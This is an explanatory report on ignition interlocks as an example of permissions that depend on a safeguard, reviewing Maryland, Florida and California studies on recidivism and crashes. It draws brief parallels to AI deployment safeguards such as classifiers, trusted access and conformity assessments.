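# AI deployment permissions conditional on verified safeguards, judged by the record of ignition interlocks

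## How a permission that depends on a safeguard works

An ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition that stops the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. American courts and licensing agencies use it mainly for people convicted of drunk driving, who may drive during a license suspension, or get a full license back afterwards, only if they have one in the car. This is a conditional permission, which allows something otherwise forbidden only while a stated safeguard is present and working. Lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write similar rules for AI, under which a company may release a model, or a customer may use it, only while certain protections are in place. Most of these rules are too new to have much of a record, but interlock studies of arrests and crashes go back to about 1990.

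### The device and its origin

*Ignition Interlocks* (Mayer, 2019), a guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists four parts of an interlock. A breath sensor in the passenger compartment connects to a control unit in the engine compartment, which lets the engine start only after an acceptable breath sample. A tamper-proof mounting protects the control unit. A retest system requires further samples while the engine runs, for instance every 10 to 15 minutes. A recorder logs the results and any other data the state wants.

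Most states set the interlock limit at 0.02 grams of alcohol per deciliter. This is stricter than the limit for other drivers, which was 0.08 in all 50 states as of Voas (2014). That review, *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, treats anything under 0.02 as zero. A driver who fails the test is locked out, which means the car will not start and the driver must wait before trying again.

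*Key Features for Ignition Interlock Programs* (Marques and Voas, 2010) gives two reasons for the retests: a sober friend could blow into the device and then hand over the wheel, or the driver could start sober and drink on the road. According to Mayer, the device never interferes with a running engine, so after a failed retest it sounds the horn or flashes the lights until the driver switches off the engine or gives an acceptable sample. The interlock can therefore block drunk driving only when the driver starts the car. After that, it can only raise an alarm and keep a record.

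The interlock's designers added the record to catch engines that had started without a breath test. Researchers later found that the number of lockouts it logs for a driver predicts recidivism, meaning a new drunk-driving arrest or conviction, after the device is removed.

Early designs did not measure alcohol. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, describe a prototype called the "Quick Key" that tested reaction time, but reaction times varied so much that it often failed sober drivers. The car-parts maker Borg-Warner built the first interlock in 1969, according to Marques and Voas, and a year later engineers showed the US Department of Transportation a car with a breath-testing version. Suspending a license protected other road users, but the offender could lose their livelihood, which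 also hurt their family. The interlock appealed at the time because it seemed to protect road users without putting offenders out of work.

The ignition interlock took two decades to become practical. The semiconductor sensors of the 1980s drifted out of calibration and reacted to substances other than alcohol. Manufacturers replaced them with fuel cells, which are specific to alcohol, only in the early 1990s. California authorized a pilot in a few counties in 1986, other states followed, and NHTSA issued its first technical standard in 1992. By 2014, more than 300,000 devices were in use, according to Voas. But most offenders who had a choice had taken the suspension, contrary to the expectation that they would welcome the chance to drive.

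### The general form

The interlock belongs to a wider family of rules that legal scholars call the "permit power", in which a legislature forbids an activity by statute and lets an agency authorize it on terms the agency sets. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2014) answer the law professor Richard Epstein, who had called the practice a racket, and concede that the power is vast and open to abuse. A conditional permission is narrower, because its main term is a piece of technology that must keep working after the agency grants the permit.

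A permission that depends on a safeguard has five elements: a default ban, a certified safeguard, monitoring, a penalty for evasion and a rule for ending the requirement.

With interlocks, the ban is the license suspension. According to *Mandating ignition interlocks* (2026), a fact sheet from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, offenders in about half the states can legally drive during a suspension after conviction only with an interlock. Some other states still grant hardship licenses, for trips such as commuting, without requiring the device, and offenders who qualify have little reason to want an interlock. A ban can also be too strict for the permission to work. Elder and colleagues describe states whose legislatures told judges to order interlocks for repeat offenders while other statutes barred the same people from driving at all. Few judges ordered interlocks for cars that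 their owners could not legally drive.

Certification is a finding, by an authority or a body it accepts, that the safeguard meets a stated standard. For interlocks, most of the standard's technical content comes from NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013). With the limit at 0.02, a conforming device must let the car start in all of 20 trials with alcohol-free air. It may wrongly block one start in 20 at a concentration of 0.008, and wrongly allow one in 20 at 0.032. Testers repeat the trials in extreme cold and damp heat, and they also try to cheat the device. If they hot-wire the engine or push-start the car, the device passes if its recorder shows that the engine ran without a breath test. The car must not start when they squeeze in air from a plastic bag, or bubble it through warm water in a foam coffee cup to imitate breath.

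These specifications are voluntary, and each state decides which devices to accept. In New York, for example, manufacturers send their devices to independent laboratories, and the state Department of Health approves them after reviewing the laboratories' reports. NHTSA and the department both call for new testing after any change that could affect performance, including software changes. This testing covers only the device. NHTSA deliberately left the running of programs to the states, and a device could pass every test while its owner avoided it by driving another car.

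Monitoring usually means a service visit about every 30 days, when the provider downloads the record and looks for tampering. Elder and colleagues warn that programs may become less effective if they grow without adding staff to do this work. In some early programs, judges' orders to install interlocks often never reached the motor vehicle department, and a police officer who stopped an offender could not tell that the car should have had one.

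The available penalties depend heavily on whether a court or a licensing agency runs the program. Marques and Voas recommend a significant sanction, such as house arrest or a monitoring bracelet, for drivers who alter the interlock. A court can impose that or threaten jail. A licensing agency can only withhold the license, which puts the offender back under the driving ban. That is a weak threat to anyone willing to drive without a license.

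The simplest rule is to end the requirement after a fixed term, which ran from 5 to 36 months in the programs that Elder and colleagues reviewed. Some states let offenders avoid the interlock by not applying for a license until the term has passed. Florida stopped this by requiring the interlock period however long the offender delays. The main alternative is to make removal depend on conduct. Marques and Voas propose requiring three to six months of driving with no alcohol lockouts before a full license. Wisconsin adopted a law on "compliance-based removal" in April 2026, according to the *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). Such rules need proof that the person is still driving, since an offender could otherwise park the car for the last few months and record no lockouts.

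The AI cases have the same elements to varying degrees. Some carmakers' hands-free driving systems work only while a sensor confirms that the driver is paying attention. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was released, withdrawn and restored in a dispute that centred on its safeguards. Trusted access schemes give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted, so checks on the person replace part of the technical protection. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems will need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets legal requirements, and some US bills would also make market access depend on an assessment of safeguards. Open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are the hard case because the developer cannot keep a safeguard in place once the files are public.

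### Compared with what?

Whether a conditional permission reduces harm depends on the alternative. An interlock program can be compared with a ban, under which offenders' licenses stay suspended, or with permission to drive without an interlock. The same program can compare well with one alternative and badly with the other.

Researchers have mostly compared interlocks with a driving ban, and interlocks do clearly better at preventing re-arrests for drunk driving. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a summary from a US panel that reviews public health measures, reports a median reduction of 67 percent while the interlock is on the car. However, in a Quebec study that Elder and colleagues reviewed, first-time offenders with interlocks had 3.56 times the crash risk of suspended drivers, and repeat offenders had 2.16 times the risk.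 For single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a proxy for drunk-driving crashes, the ratios were 1.05 and 0.46, and neither differed significantly from 1. The overall crash risk was probably higher because people who may drive legally drive more, and some of them crash while sober.

An evaluation of an older California program found the same thing. Participants were 84 percent more likely to crash than the comparison group, who were not supposed to be driving, yet their crash rate was close to that of California drivers in general. The California DMV (2021), the state's licensing agency, later reported fewer repeat offenses but a larger rise in crashes among interlock users in a four-county pilot.

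There is less direct evidence comparing interlocks with unguarded permission, because a state would have to give convicted offenders ordinary licenses to collect it. The closest substitute is data on the same drivers after the device is removed. Their re-arrest rates then rise to about the level of offenders who never had one, which suggests that the device was keeping the rate down. The choice of baseline is just as open for AI. A developer may release a model with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. The developer can point to how much worse the model would be without them, but a critic can reply that the proper baseline was not releasing the model.

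### A formula for harm relative to a ban

A little arithmetic shows how the comparison with a ban can go either way. Set the harm that a group of offenders would do under a ban at 1. It is not zero, because bans leak: Voas cites research in which up to 80 percent of suspended drivers drove anyway. Now offer the group a conditional permission. Let u be the share who fit the safeguard, e the reduction in harm per unit of activity (per mile driven, say), and x the amount of the activity that permitted people do, as a multiple of what banned people do. Those who fit the safeguard contribute u·x·(1−e). The rest remain under the ban and contribute 1−u. Together:

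harm relative to a ban = u·x·(1−e) + (1−u)

As an invented example, suppose 40 percent install the safeguard and it removes 65 percent of the harm per mile, so u = 0.4 and e = 0.65. The last column of the table divides the result by x to compare it with a world where everyone in the group drives that much without a safeguard.

| x (activity compared with a ban) | Harm relative to a ban | Harm relative to permission without the safeguard |
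|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.34 |

When permitted drivers cover three times the distance, the program does slightly more harm than the ban and about a third of the harm of open permission. The program and the ban do equal harm at x = 1/(1−e), here about 2.9, whatever the share u. Higher compliance reduces harm below that point and increases it above. At x = 3, for example, doubling u to 0.8 raises the harm from 1.02 to 1.04.

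The formula assumes that people who install the safeguard and people who do not are equally risky to begin with. But Elder and colleagues report that interlock users in several studies were older or had higher incomes, which might make them safer, while those in other studies had more offenses or more serious ones. If the people who install the device would have caused less than their share of the harm anyway, the program reduces or increases harm by less than the formula predicts, though the break-even point does not change.

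Published studies that compare interlock users with suspended drivers measure x·(1−e) rather than e alone, because their results reflect both the extra driving and the protection. Voas reports a 64 percent reduction in re-arrests, which means a product of 0.36. If the users in those studies drove twice as much as the suspended drivers, the reduction per mile would have been 82 percent. The value of e also depends on which harm is counted. A breath test can prevent many drunk crashes but almost no sober ones, so e is large for drunk crashes and small for crashes of every kind, and the Quebec figures show the same split. The formula also leaves out the benefit of the activity. The interlock was originally intended to get offenders to work, and a legislature might reasonably accept a result of 1.02 in exchange for that benefit.

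### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply to each interlock program and each AI regime. The first is how many people fit the safeguard at all. This is u, which has usually been low for interlocks. The second is how people get around the safeguard. They can defeat the device or switch to something that has no safeguard, such as another car or another AI model. Both lower e, but certification tests detect only defeat of the device. The third is what happens after the safeguard comes off. The formula covers only the time while the condition is in force, and a program that merely postpones the harm is worth less than one that changes behavior. The fourth is who can afford the safeguard or qualify for the permission. Two programs with the same u can still differ here if, in one of them, the people left under the ban are simply those who could not pay.

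## Maryland's randomized trials: effects during and after the interlock

In two trials, Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration (MVA) returned licenses to repeat offenders and required a randomly chosen half to drive only with an interlock. Because both halves could drive legally, the trials compare permission to drive with and without the safeguard, which few other interlock studies do.

The control drivers' licenses barred them from driving after any drinking, and most had to report regularly to a probation monitor, who checked that they attended treatment and stayed sober. The interlock's measured benefit was therefore its advantage over supervision by a person, and would probably have been even larger compared with a license that had no conditions.

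### One year with the interlock

Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses*, followed 1,387 drivers for two years. Each had at least two alcohol-related traffic violations in the previous five years or three in the previous ten. All of them had lost their licenses and applied to get them back, and a board of physicians had judged them recovered enough to drive. The interlock restriction lasted 12 months. Drivers had 45 days to install the device, and the MVA suspended those who did not. Those without a car could sign a waiver promising not to own or drive one without an interlock.

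In the interlock group, 57 percent of drivers installed the device, 23 percent signed a waiver, and 7 percent did each for part of the year. The other 14 percent failed to comply and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues kept all 698 drivers in the interlock group for the analysis. This approach, called intention-to-treat, compares everyone assigned to a program with everyone not assigned, whether or not they complied.

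Comparing only the installers with the controls could bias the result, because people who install a device within weeks of getting a letter are probably more careful, or more anxious to keep their licenses, than people who ignore the letter. They might reoffend less even without a device. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if the researchers keep everyone in the analysis. The result then describes the whole rule, including its effect on people who evade it, and reveals less about the device. The effect of the whole rule is more useful to a legislature deciding whether to offer a conditional permission.

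During the year of restriction, 17 drivers in the interlock group (2.4 percent) committed a new alcohol-related violation, against 46 controls (6.7 percent). The relative risk was 0.36 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63), a reduction of 64 percent. Ten of the 17 reoffended after installing an interlock, presumably by driving another car or defeating the device. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a driver makes at least 200 drunk trips for each arrest, so if police were equally likely to catch both groups, the difference of 29 offenders corresponds to several thousand drunk trips.

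Some of the difference could have come from fewer people in the interlock group driving. Within the first year, 81 percent of them got a license, compared with 87 percent of the controls. Beck and colleagues say this gap was not significant, although a six-point gap between groups of nearly 700 ordinarily would be. The gap is still much too small to explain a 64 percent reduction.

The interlock group's advantage did not continue into the second year, after the restriction had ended. Among drivers who had not reoffended in the first year, 3.5 percent of the interlock group and 2.6 percent of the controls reoffended in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Over both years together, 5.9 percent of the interlock group and 9.1 percent of the controls reoffended, a statistically significant difference.

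So the interlock prevented most of these offenses rather than postponing them. If it had only postponed them, most of the 29 missing offenders should have appeared in the interlock group's second year, but that group had only seven more offenders than the controls (24 against 17). Beck and colleagues suggest that chronic offenders who reoffend tend to do so in the first year after they get their licenses back, and that the interlock kept them from doing so during that year. The controls' own rate fell by more than half from the first year to the second. The second-year comparison is also biased slightly against the interlock, because it excluded everyone who had reoffended in the first year, which removed 46 of the riskiest controls but only 17 of the riskiest drivers in the interlock group.

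### Two years with the interlock

Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers*, repeated the trial with 1,927 drivers and doubled both periods, to two years of restriction and two years of follow-up. They ran the analysis about six years after the last driver enrolled, because a violation in Maryland could take up to 1.75 years to reach the driving record. After adjustment for age, earlier violations and other characteristics, the interlock group's risk of a new violation was 36 percent lower during the program, 26 percent lower in the two years after it and 32 percent lower over all four years.

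Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in a registry of prevention programs, gives the reduction after the program as 32 percent, but that is the four-year figure. The error matters a little because Blueprints certifies only the two-year version of the program, on the ground that its effect lasted.

| | One-year trial | Two-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers (interlock group / controls) | 698 / 689 | 944 / 983 |
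| Installed the interlock | 57% | 56% |
| Signed a waiver | 23% | 10% |
| Interlock for part of the time, waiver for the rest | 7% | 12% |
| Failed to comply and stayed suspended | 14% | 22% |
| Risk of a new violation during the restriction | 64% lower | 36% lower |
| Risk after the restriction | 33% higher (not significant) | 26% lower |
| Risk over the whole study | 36% lower | 32% lower |

According to Rauch and colleagues, no earlier interlock study had found significantly less recidivism among interlock drivers than among controls after the program ended. For every 100 drivers, the interlock group had about three fewer violations than the controls during the program and about three fewer in the two years after it, so roughly half of the benefit came when the devices were no longer required. The estimate for the later period is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs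 from a reduction of about 2 percent to one of about 44 percent.

Rauch and colleagues think the longer program may have conditioned the drivers. After two years of breath tests, a driver comes to expect that the car will not start after drinking, and that expectation may persist once the device is removed. They had no data to test this. A difference in counting may also partly explain the contrast with the first trial. Rauch and colleagues' figure for the later period appears to include everyone originally assigned, even drivers who had already reoffended during the program, whereas Beck and colleagues dropped such drivers. Keeping them preserves the balance that random assignment created, so the second trial is the fairer test of what happens after removal.

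The reduction during the program was much smaller than in the first trial, and Rauch and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker enforcement. In the first trial, MVA staff watched the drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules or sent them back to the physicians. By the second trial, the MVA had replaced the program's entire staff, and the new staff hardly enforced anything. They tracked who had installed an interlock but ignored the device's records. Drivers disconnected the device, refused retests or repeatedly blew over the legal limit without penalty. At the end of the two years, the MVA sent participants a letter congratulating them on completing the program.

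Other explanations fit less well. The two groups moved further apart over the two years, when they should have drawn closer together if the effect of a longer program had worn off. More drivers failed to comply in the second trial, but the results were also worse among those who installed the interlock, whose risk relative to the controls was 0.38 in the first trial and 0.49 in the second. Rauch and colleagues could not rule out a change in policing, because Maryland lowered its legal limit from 0.10 to 0.08 in October 2001, in the middle of the trial.

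In the second trial, drivers who failed to comply had 1.31 times the risk of the controls, even though the controls had licenses and the noncompliant drivers did not. Suspension did not keep these people from driving drunk. The program cut risk by about a third in the intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone assigned to it. Comparing only the installers with the controls would have overstated the reduction as half.

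Neither trial counted crashes, so it is unclear whether crashes during the extra sober driving that a license allows offset some of the gain. Both trials also drew on a selected group of people who had served their suspension, applied for a license and satisfied a medical board. In the first trial 86 percent of them accepted the interlock conditions, and in the second 78 percent did, far more than where offenders could wait out a short suspension instead.

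### Closer monitoring

The same research group then tested the enforcement explanation directly in its third trial, which covered 2,168 repeat offenders, all in Maryland's interlock program. Staff of the research company Westat closely monitored one group of offenders, while the MVA gave the other its standard monitoring. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (Voas, Tippetts and colleagues, 2016) describes the close monitoring as a mix of supportive messages for good behavior and additional sanctions for breaking the rules.

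The researchers used the interlock's records to calculate violations per 1,000 engine starts. Closely monitored drivers failed significantly fewer breath tests when starting the car. They also disconnected the device less often and failed or refused fewer retests, but those differences could have been due to chance. Their rates were also significantly lower on two summary measures that combined different kinds of violation. In both groups, most kinds of violation became rarer the longer drivers had the interlock.

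The third trial supports Rauch and colleagues' explanation of the gap between the first two but does not prove it, because it measured drivers' behavior with the device rather than new arrests. Drivers who learn that someone reads the interlock record may drink less before driving, or may take another car on evenings when they would fail the breath test, and the record cannot distinguish between the two.

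### What the systematic reviews add

Two reviews of the wider literature agree more with the first Maryland trial than with the second. *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism* (2004), by Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy for the Cochrane Collaboration, covers one randomized trial and ten non-randomized controlled studies. Its best-known figure, a relative risk of 0.36 while the interlock is in the car, is the result of Beck and colleagues' trial alone, with the same confidence interval. The other ten studies mostly found effects in the same direction, but the reviewers worried that offenders who received interlocks differed from those who did not, and they asked for more randomized trials.

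Voas attributes the same 64 percent reduction to two meta-analyses. To the extent that the figure comes from Beck and colleagues, it is based on a comparison of two groups of licensed drivers, so it needs no correction for the extra driving that a license allows. It would then be close to e in the formula for harm relative to a ban, at least for drunk-driving offenses.

Elder and colleagues added four newer studies to the Cochrane set, for 15 in all. These studies produced the Task Force's median reduction of 67 percent, and they usually compared interlock users with suspended drivers. Comparisons with suspended drivers and with licensed drivers give nearly the same result, even though suspended drivers should have been driving less, which would make interlocks look less effective. The populations differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the most likely explanation is that suspension did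 little to stop drunk driving by people inclined to it, which fits the high risk among Maryland's noncompliers.

Neither review found any lasting benefit. Elder and colleagues ended their search in December 2007, before Rauch and colleagues published, but in 2014 Voas still treated the second Maryland trial as the only exception. One large randomized trial with a borderline result therefore suggests a lasting effect, while more than a dozen studies, most of them weaker in design, do not. A program of two years or more may have some lasting effect, but a legislature would be unwise to count on it.

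### Why the effect usually fades

Drivers get better at passing the test. Voas and colleagues cite a study of 7,433 offenders on interlocks. In the first three months, 54 percent had at least one lockout, compared with 22 percent in the last three months of a two-year term.

Offenders can avoid driving drunk by drinking less, driving less, or doing as much of both but at separate times. Voas describes research on about 300 offenders in Canada that points to the third. Researchers took blood, hair and urine samples when the offenders entered the interlock program and again when the device was removed. They measured six biomarkers, substances that show how much a person has drunk over the preceding days or months, and found that the offenders' total drinking had not changed. Other studies counted engine starts and found no large change in driving either. The offenders seem to have moved their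 drinking to times when they did not need the car. Once the device is removed, they no longer have that reason to be careful about timing, and the drinking that led to the original offense continues.

*The impact of interlock installation on driving behavior and drinking behavior*, a study of offenders in New York, is more encouraging. It concludes that interlock users make some changes in how much, how and where they drink. A habit of keeping drinking separate from driving could also last even if the drinking stays the same, which is one way to reconcile the Canadian biomarkers with the lasting effect in Maryland's second trial.

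Some drivers never adapt to the interlock, and its records can be used to identify them. A study of 19,959 first offenders in Florida, also described by Voas, sorted them into five levels by how many lockouts they had during their six months on the device. Drivers with more lockouts committed more drunk-driving offenses in the years after the device was removed. Each lockout records an occasion when the driver had been drinking and tried to start the car, and a driver who does this often with an interlock is likely to do it without one. Lockouts therefore predict later offenses without causing them, and officials can use the record to direct extra help or restrictions to the drivers most likely to need them.

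### Treatment after repeated lockouts

Florida has used lockouts in this way since 2008. It counts a violation only after two lockouts within four hours, with the second confirming the first, because alcohol left in the mouth can produce a false reading. The threshold is lenient, since the interlock prevents the car from starting only above a concentration of 0.05. After three violations, the state orders the driver into alcohol treatment. A counselor draws up an individual plan, which usually takes 8 to 12 weeks, and the interlock stays on until the counselor certifies that the driver has completed it. A driver who refuses treatment loses the interlock permit and goes back to a revoked license.

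Voas and colleagues compared 640 repeat offenders whom the state had ordered into treatment with 806 whom it had not, because they had only one or two violations. They matched the groups on prior record, performance on the interlock and time with the device. After the interlock was removed, recidivism was 32 percent lower among the treated drivers (confidence interval 9 to 49 percent). The researchers estimate that treatment prevented about 41 arrests, at a cost of roughly $300 per person.

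This is the most encouraging result on lasting change outside Maryland, but the drivers were not randomly assigned. Some differences between the groups would make treatment look worse than it is, such as the fact that every treated driver had shown more trouble with the interlock than the people in the comparison group. Other differences would make it look better. In the comparison group, 58 percent had three or more previous offenses, compared with 45 percent of treated drivers, though the analysis adjusted for prior record.

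The selection of drivers is a harder problem, because Voas and colleagues included only those who had completed their time on the interlock and had it removed. Since Florida required treated drivers to finish their treatment plans first, those who refused or dropped out would mostly be missing from the treated group. The comparison group had no such requirement. People who finish treatment are probably lower-risk than those who drop out, so this difference in selection may explain some of the 32 percent. The researchers liken their study to an intention-to-treat analysis because they had no treatment records, but a true intention-to-treat analysis would have followed everyone from the day of the order.

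The program also reached few offenders. The 640 drivers were 2.3 percent of the 27,736 repeat offenders who installed interlocks during the study period, although many of the others were still on the device or had only recently come off it. Voas and colleagues argue for a lower threshold. A threshold of six lockouts, for example, would include 14.5 percent of interlock users. It is unknown whether treatment would help these milder cases as much.

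### Removal after a clean record

Compliance-based removal uses the same record but adds no treatment. By 2023, 33 states and the District of Columbia had laws that extend the interlock term after violations, though some leave the decision to a court or agency.

Such a law could work by keeping the riskiest drivers on the device for longer, even if it changes nobody's habits. It might also give them a reason to change sooner. Either effect is hard to measure because a driver's own violations determine whether the state extends the term. According to Voas, first offenders in Florida who left the interlock on schedule after six months then reoffended at about 2 percent a year. Those whose term the state had extended, to as much as 12 months, reoffended at about 4 percent a year. The rates almost certainly differ because the state extended the term only for drivers with three or more violations,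 who were more dangerous to begin with. A fair test would extend the term for a random half of the drivers who reach the threshold and count offenses in both halves from the same date.

No study of compliance-based removal laws is yet as careful as Maryland's trials. *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism* (2023), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, compares two states that had such laws with two that did not. Between 2016 and 2019, 1.7 percent of drivers who installed an interlock in Tennessee and 3.7 percent in Washington had another drunk-driving offense. In Arkansas and Iowa, which lacked the laws, the figures were 5.6 and 6.0 percent. The interlock vendor Intoxalock and a company called Consumer Safety Technology helped fund the study, and a vendor has an interest in laws that keep devices in cars longer.

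The report calls the finding correlational and a first step, and even that may be generous. It covers four states chosen largely because they could supply data in time, and it has installation records for only about a third of the offenders. It does not adjust for differences between the states' drivers, policing or other laws. A second measure counted a driver as a recidivist if the interlock stayed in the car more than 15 days past the required date. On this measure Tennessee still did best, at 11.5 percent, but Washington did worst, at 63.1 percent, with Arkansas and Iowa in between. This is a poor test of the laws, because a law that extends terms will produce late removals when it works. Late removals are also not a reliable sign of violations, since Arkansas had no such law and 42 percent of its drivers with a single offense still removed the device late.

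The same removal data suggest another explanation for the main result, that Tennessee's drivers may have done better because more of them still had the interlock in their cars. Among drivers with a single offense, 77 percent in Iowa took it out early, against about 1 percent in Tennessee. GHSA counts offenses from the date of installation, so its recidivism rates cover both the time with the interlock and the time after it.

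## California's four-county pilot: who installs, and what happens to crashes

California's pilot required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving in four counties, most of whom had shown no interest in getting a license. Maryland had tested the device on people who had applied for a license and satisfied a medical board. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then counted repeat offenses and also crashes, which the Maryland researchers had not counted.

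### The rule and who accepted it

The pilot covered Alameda, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Tulare counties. Under Assembly Bill 91, it was to run from July 2010 to January 2016, but it expired at the end of 2018, according to *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov, 2024). Convicted drivers had to install an interlock in every vehicle they owned or drove before the DMV would give them even a restricted license. The required period ran from 5 months for a first offense to 48 months for a fourth.

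The interlock was in addition to the ordinary penalties. A first offense brought a six-month suspension, a second a two-year suspension, and a third a revocation of three to four years. Repeat offenders normally had to serve 12 months before applying for an interlock license, although a separate statewide law let many second offenders apply after 90 days and third offenders after six months. Applicants also had to attend a treatment program, show proof of insurance and pay fees.

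The DMV ran the pilot because judges had often failed to order interlocks under earlier laws. A 1993 law required them to order the device for every repeat offender, but even in 2015 fewer than 20 percent of repeat offenders received an order. Judges thought many of them had no car or could not afford the device. Under the pilot, the DMV wrote to each offender as soon as a court reported the conviction, and offenders with no access to a vehicle had 30 days to request an exemption.

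The installation rate in the pilot counties rose from 2.1 percent before the pilot to 42.4 percent during it, while the rate in the rest of the state rose from 2.5 to 4.3 percent. Within the pilot counties, 46.7 percent of first offenders installed an interlock, compared with 33.2 percent of second offenders and 15.7 percent of those with three or more offenses. Timing probably explains some of that gap, since the figures cover only the pilot's first three years and repeat offenders had to wait longer before they could apply.

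A rate of 42 percent is still high for a program that lets people refuse. Voas cites a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which participation ranged from less than 1 percent to 64 percent, with a median of 13 percent. He puts the usual rate at 10 to 20 percent where the alternative is a short suspension. California's rate was higher, probably because offenders who sat out the suspension still needed an interlock to get a license back.

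Even so, more than half of the offenders did not install an interlock. Up to 80 percent of suspended drivers drive anyway, and according to Voas they see little risk of being caught, because police need a reason to stop a car before they can check the driver's license. But interlock users have to pay for the device and accept monitoring. Courts also cannot make people install a device in a car they do not own, and many offenders drive cars registered to someone else. Installation rates rise substantially when the alternative is house arrest or jail, as they did in New Mexico.

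### Repeat offenses in the pilot counties

In the DMV's first evaluation, *General Deterrent Evaluation of the Ignition Interlock Pilot Program in California*, Chapman, Daoud and Masten (2015) tracked county-wide monthly drunk-driving convictions per 100,000 licensed drivers from 2007 to 2013, adjusting for trends in the rest of the state. They found no significant fall in first, second or later convictions. When they included drivers convicted of alcohol- or drug-related reckless driving instead, the rate for second offenders was 3.7 percent higher during the pilot.

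This was a weak test of the device. An interlock goes into the car after a conviction, so it can prevent a first conviction only by deterring people who have never been caught. It could prevent second and third convictions, but most people at risk of those had no interlock.

The second evaluation, California DMV's *Specific Deterrent Evaluation of the Ignition Interlock Pilot Program in California* (2016), followed individual drivers. An intention-to-treat analysis matched all offenders in the pilot counties with similar offenders elsewhere in California. Another analysis matched offenders who had obtained an interlock license with offenders whose licenses stayed suspended or revoked. The DMV followed first offenders for 12 months after conviction, second offenders for 30 months and the rest for 42 months.

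The intention-to-treat results were disappointing. Among 60,091 matched pairs of first offenders, the pilot made no detectable difference to new drunk-driving convictions. Second offenders outside the pilot counties had a 10.8 percent lower risk of a new conviction than those inside them, and a 16.2 percent lower risk of any drunk-driving incident. Incidents include convictions, license suspensions after arrest, alcohol- or drug-related crashes and failures to appear in court. Third and later offenders also had a lower risk of an incident outside the pilot counties, by 16.7 percent, but their convictions did not differ significantly.

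A rule requiring interlocks might increase drunk driving, even though the device itself seems unlikely to. The DMV cites its former researcher David DeYoung, who argued that each new condition for getting a license back persuades more offenders to give up on having one, which puts them beyond the reach of treatment and monitoring. Differences between the counties are another possible explanation. The DMV matched drivers on their records and demographic characteristics, but it could not match Los Angeles with another county that had the same traffic and policing.

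### Interlock licenses compared with suspension

The second comparison gave much more striking results. The table shows hazard ratios, which compare how quickly new convictions or crashes occur in the two groups. A ratio of 0.5 means that drivers with an interlock license had half the risk of suspended drivers at a given time, and a ratio of 2 means they had twice the risk.

| Offenders (matched pairs) | New drunk-driving conviction | Crash of any kind |
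|---|---|---|
| First offense (27,295) | Days 0–182: 0.27; days 183–365: 0.57 | Days 0–99: 1.09 (not significant); days 100–199: 1.57; days 200–365: 1.98 |
| Second offense (7,315) | Days 0–364: 0.33; days 365–730: 0.41; later: 0.83 (not significant) | Days 0–299: 1.17 (not significant); days 300–730: 1.58; later: 2.16 |
| Third or later offense (1,100) | Whole 42 months: 0.29 | Whole 42 months: 1.49 |

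The advantage in convictions faded for first and second offenders around the time the devices would have come off, as in most earlier studies. It lasted for third offenders, who had to keep the interlock for two to three years of the 42 months.

These figures probably overstate how much the device reduced recidivism. The DMV began counting at conviction, before most offenders could have had an interlock license. Second offenders had to wait at least 90 days and often a year, yet those who would later get a license already had a third as many convictions as the comparison group in the first year. One reason may be that people who were arrested again in those months were less likely to later qualify for a license. They would then have been counted in the suspended group, where their new offenses made the interlock look more effective. The gap between these ratios and the intention-to-treat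 results also suggests that the ratios overstate the effect.

The crash results are less open to this problem, because a sober crash does not usually stop someone from getting a license. The DMV also checked whether suspended drivers were hiding their crashes. Minor crashes are easier to leave unreported than injury crashes, so underreporting should have raised the share of injury crashes among the suspended group's reported crashes. That share did not differ significantly between the groups.

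### Why drivers with interlock licenses crashed more

The simplest explanation, which also fits the Quebec crashes, is that people who can drive legally drive more. Suspended drivers who stay on the road probably make fewer trips and take more care, since any police stop could expose them.

The timing fits this explanation well. For first and second offenders, the two groups crashed at similar rates while both were likely to be suspended, and their rates diverged only when one group could get licenses. The ratio for second offenders was highest after two years. By then many of them would have finished their 12 months with the interlock, so the comparison was increasingly between ordinary licensed drivers and suspended ones. If the device itself caused crashes, for example by distracting drivers during retests, the gap should have narrowed once the interlocks were removed.

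DeYoung, Tashima and Masten (2005), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Ignition Interlock in California*, had earlier found a similar difference between restrictions and permissions. Among people caught driving on a license suspended for drunk driving, those whom a court ordered to install an interlock, or to drive only a car that had one, were 24 percent less likely to crash than similar offenders without such an order. But second offenders who installed an interlock and received a restricted license were 130 percent more likely to crash than those who remained suspended. The court order mainly added a restriction for people already banned from driving, while the restricted license lifted part of the ban.

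In the formula for harm relative to a ban, the crash ratio is x·(1−e), where e is small for crashes of all kinds. A ratio of 1.98 would mean that first offenders with licenses drove about twice as much as suspended ones, or somewhat more if the interlock prevented some of their crashes. That difference is believable, but nobody measured it. Interlocks can record a car's mileage, but suspended drivers have no equivalent record and have reason to hide how much they drive.

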